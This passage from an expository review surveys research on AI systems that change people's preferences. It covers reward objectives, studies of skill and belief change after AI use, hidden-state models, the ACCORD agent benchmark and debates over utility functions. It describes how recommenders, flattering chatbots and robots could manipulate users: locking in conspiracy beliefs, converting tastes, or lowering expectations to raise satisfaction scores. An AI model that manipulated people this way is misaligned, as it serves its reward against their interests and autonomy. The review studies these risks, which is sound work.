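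Final reward gives the AI even more freedom. The app could play nine rounds of techno to a listener who dislikes it and get her to like it in the last round, and the total would still be 18.

Under initial reward, the AI gains nothing from a new taste as such, but it can lock a person into their initial preferences. Suppose a recommender's user believes conspiracy theories at the start and later loses interest in them. The AI still scores best by showing him more, which makes him a believer again. Initial reward can also move people away from the preferences it serves. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and keeps encouraging him once he is a poet and hates it. Natural-shifts reward fails in the same case, because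 he would have kept his ambition without the AI.

A myopic AI has no incentive to change people for the sake of later reward, but it may change them by accident. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later, so only an AI that looks further ahead would avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding this problem was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some harmful influence but introduces other kinds.

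The constrained objective and ParetoUD are the most cautious. ParetoUD picks a policy that every possible self rates at least as highly as inaction. No other policy that meets this condition is better for one self without being worse for another. Under the listener's old taste, inaction scores 10, the highest score any plan can get, so the app may only play folk. Inaction is also the only acceptable policy in many of the paper's examples. This is a serious drawback for tutors and therapy chatbots, which are meant to change people.

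Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right taste, but the model doesn't determine which one that is. Carroll and colleagues show this with two stories that share the same numbers. Under the person's original θ, inaction is worth 10 and influence −100; under the new θ, they are worth −100 and 100. In one story, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, a digital trainer can nudge Diana to exercise, which she resents until she has started. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but might want it to nudge Diana, and no formula that uses only the numbers can give both results.

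Developers may already be choosing among these objectives without noticing. Training a recommender on clicks resembles optimising real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. RLHF resembles optimising final reward when evaluators judge an answer after reading it. Fitting a reward model once and then optimising it over long conversations resembles optimising initial reward. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these matches are approximate.

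### Evidence that systems influence people

Carroll and colleagues mention chatbots that flatter their users and recommenders that serve clickbait, two documented kinds of influence that fit the theory. Both suggest that training on approval or engagement can reward a system for influencing a person's judgement instead of serving her. Neither shows a system giving someone a lasting new preference because it is easier to satisfy.

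The evidence that software can affect people at all is stronger. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to the feed shifted the emotions users expressed. It also cites a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less polarised and reported greater well-being. But researchers designed the feed changes in the first study, and the second measured the effect of the whole platform, so neither isolates the effect of an algorithm that learned to influence users because doing so raised its reward.

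#### Skills and beliefs after the AI has gone

Changes in skill are easier to measure because researchers can take the AI away and test the person alone. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) examines four such experiments and reanalyses the data from three of them.

In the first study, by Vicente and colleagues, 86 medical students practised a diagnostic task. Some had advice from a simulated AI that was right about most cases but consistently wrong about one difficult kind. When they later worked alone, these students made errors on 26% of cases of that kind, compared with 1% for students who had practised without AI. On new, evenly balanced cases, they chose the answer that matched the AI's bias 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the other students. They made slightly fewer errors on other cases, almost none compared with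 2%. A single shift in where they drew the line between two diagnoses could explain all three results.

Cabitza and Vicente varied how an AI supported medical students during training. They analysed 221 students, who then worked alone on 30 cases that depended on a rule they hadn't been told. Students who had learned after each training case whether they and the AI were right scored 56%, compared with 48% for those who had received only advice and 46% for those who had also seen the AI's confidence. But the correct answer to all 30 cases was "positive", so the first group may simply have become more likely to answer "positive". That group did worse than the others on cases with known rules, and overall scores were about the same.

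Bastani and colleagues gave school mathematics classes a plain chatbot, a chatbot designed as a tutor, or no AI. Minutes after practising, the students took an exam without AI. The table shows differences from the classes without AI, in percentage points of the maximum score:

| Type of AI | Practice with AI | Exam without AI | 95% interval for the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | +13.7 | −5.4 | −12.4 to +1.5 |
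| Tutor | +36.1 | −0.4 | −4.2 to +3.3 |

The original paper reported a statistically significant drop in exam scores with the plain chatbot. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues find that the drop isn't significant once the analysis allows for the small number of classes (44). The interval still includes a large drop, so the data don't rule out harm. They do show that a big gain during practice is a poor guide to what students can do alone.

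Corbett and Tangen studied 375 people who strongly believed a myth about psychology. At first, a personalised AI dialogue weakened the belief more than a textbook correction or a neutral AI conversation did. Two months later, the personalised dialogue and the textbook correction both still outperformed the neutral conversation.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite other studies that found both gains and losses in skill. People wrote better on their own after practising with AI, but in an observational study, doctors detected fewer precancerous growths unaided after routinely using AI in colonoscopies. All of these studies measured skills, judgements or beliefs, not what people wanted. Carroll and colleagues define θ broadly enough that correcting a belief also changes θ, though few people would object to that change.

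### Models that track the person's hidden state

Three frameworks from 2026 explicitly model the person's changing state. One uses it to measure an AI's lasting effects on the person, another uses it for planning, and the third limits how much the AI may change it.

#### Residual human states

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a person by a list X of features such as competence, reliance on AI, bias and agency. One round produces a visible result Y and a new hidden state:

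Yₜ = H(Xₜ, Zₜ, Pₜ, Kₜ)

Xₜ₊₁ = T(Xₜ), where T depends on Zₜ, Pₜ, Kₜ and the time elapsed

Z is the AI system, P is the way it delivers help, and K is the task and its context. The two equations are separate because help can improve Y without improving X. The effect of an AI is the difference between the state it leaves the person in and the state an alternative, such as a textbook, would have left them in.

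That difference can shrink for two reasons. Suppose belief in a myth falls to 30 out of 100 after an AI dialogue and to 50 after a textbook correction. If the figures two months later are 40 and 50, the AI's effect has partly worn off. If they are 30 and 40, the AI's effect has lasted and belief in the textbook group has fallen further. The gap falls from 20 to 10 either way, so researchers have to report the figures for both groups.

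#### Coadaptive value alignment

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, use a POMDP whose state has two parts, (e, p). The AI sees the task state e but not the person's internal state p, such as her trust and expectations. It updates a belief about p from cues like speech and posture, and it has two rewards:

R = ⟨r_task(e, a), r_sat(e, p, a)⟩

The second is for the person's satisfaction. A robot might slow down, losing some of the first reward, to rebuild her trust.

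In a small study, students were told to steer a robot dog "competently" or "incompetently", and observers who didn't know the instruction rated the robot's competence. The correlation between instruction and rating was 0.69. This supports the assumption that a robot's behaviour affects what people think of it, but no AI in the study estimated p or used it to plan.

The second reward also gives a robot an incentive to manipulate the person. Tsoi and colleagues note that satisfaction depends partly on expectations. If satisfaction were the quality of the work minus the quality she expected, a robot could raise it from 0 to 2 by lowering her expectations from 7 to 5 while its work stayed at 7. Tsoi and colleagues accept that any AI able to influence people for good can also manipulate them. They argue that designers can limit an influence, for example by capping how fast trust may change, only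 if they model it, but they leave such safeguards to future work.

#### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran treat limits on influence as the main problem. Their model tracks the world x, the person's preferences θ and her beliefs b. All three respond to the AI's action a and to the design of the interaction m, which developers control:

P(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁ | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

The AI maximises an estimate of her well-being, subject to five requirements:

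- **Inner coherence.** The AI shouldn't set her urges, goals, identity and values against each other.
- **Reflective endorsement.** She should approve of the whole course of events when she looks back.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences shouldn't move too far from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors that shape her preferences shouldn't grow.
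- **Empowerment.** The less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement alone has the weakness of final reward, since a converted listener would mostly approve of her conversion. Bounded influence is there to prevent this. With π₀ as the baseline policy and d as a measure of distance, it limits

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

both in each round and in total. The formula has a gap, because it compares averages. Suppose that a taste runs from 0 to 1 and would stay at 0.5 under the baseline. A policy that is equally likely to push the user to 0 or to 1 leaves the average at 0.5, so Δ is zero despite the extreme influence. Comparing the full distributions of θ would close the gap. The limit on each round also caps distance, not speed as Kanwal and Tran intend. With a limit of 0.1, a sudden shift of 0.1 would pass, while a drift of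 0.02 a round would break the limit in the sixth round.

The framework has not been tested experimentally, and it does not specify the distance measure, the limits or the baseline. A baseline of no intervention suits cases of manipulation but not addiction, where leaving someone alone may do harm.

| Framework | What someone observes | What the framework assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Residual human states | Test results with and without AI, and a comparison group | That each test reflects the hidden feature it stands for, and that the groups are comparable |
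| Coadaptive value alignment | The task state and outward cues | How cues reveal the internal state, how actions change it, and how to weigh the two rewards |
| Constructive alignment | Behaviour, feedback and language | How preferences and beliefs evolve, what well-being is, and how much influence is acceptable |

### Agents facing preferences that change

*ACCORD* (2026) tests how well AI agents handle preferences that come to light or shift during a task. It has 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel scenarios, in which GPT-5.1 plays the user and follows rules about what to reveal and when. The best of the five agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received these average scores from 0 to 1 on the tasks it completed:

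| Kind of preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated | A shoe size that she gives only if asked | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | A feature she would give up if necessary | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | A colour that is out of stock, with a second choice | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | A special sole that she wants only after hearing of it | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Flexible preferences earn partial credit even when the agent fails to meet them, which raises their scores. Every agent satisfied all the preferences in fewer than 30% of scenarios. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

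Triggered preferences were the hardest for every model in shopping. In travel, three of the five models scored lower on unachievable preferences than on triggered ones under the standard prompt, although *ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest throughout. An agent can't find a triggered preference by asking the user what she wants, because she has no answer yet, so it has to show her something new.

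A second prompt made the agents decide before each action whether to raise an uncertainty with the user. It brought no consistent improvement. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that its completion rate in travel fell from 96% to 23%.

In effect, the benchmark also scores the agent against the taste the user would have had after seeing more, though whose taste should count is disputed. An agent loses points for ignoring a triggered preference even if it never mentions the feature and the user never comes to want it. This standard is reasonable for running shoes, but it would also reward a salesperson for creating a want and then filling it.

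### Whether there is a utility function to infer

Even the models in which θ changes assume that a person has some reward function at each moment. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and sometimes can't rank two options. Kanwal and Tran cite a classic experiment in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its equivalent death rate. An AI would infer a different θ depending on which rate it gave. On this view, the wording of the question partly creates the answer, whereas the biased choosers in earlier sections had a true preference that bias concealed.

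Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, adds that assuming a utility function is itself a value judgement. Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and mercy have no common scale, and argues that giving the AI several objectives only postpones the difficulty. When the AI has to act, someone must still weigh the objectives, choose arbitrarily or ask the person every time. This description is fair, but people with conflicting values face the same problem whenever they act.

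Carroll and colleagues reply that they don't need a true utility function. They define R_θ as whatever the best available learning method would produce for a person in state θ. They doubt that a single true function exists, and expect that developers couldn't find it if it did. They also prove that once someone has chosen how to score whole histories, an ordinary decision process can represent that choice. In that process, the state records everything that has happened, and the AI receives the entire score at the end.

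This reply justifies the notation better than the inference. Scoring every history still ranks every pair, so the scores can't represent options that a person finds incomparable. The definition of R_θ also depends on the learning method, which may infer a preference from a passing mood or a false belief. Carroll, who co-wrote both papers, concedes with colleagues that choosing the score is a moral question that the mathematics doesn't settle.

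Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that question with standards for each role an AI plays, agreed on by the people it affects. Such standards could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's despite their identical numbers, because people use a trainer to be pushed but don't use a news feed for that. Spizzirri's warning about fixed rules also applies to these standards. A standard might require an assistant to get the user's explicit approval. After months of growing trust, she may approve things she would once have refused, and her approval then depends on a θ that the assistant helped form.
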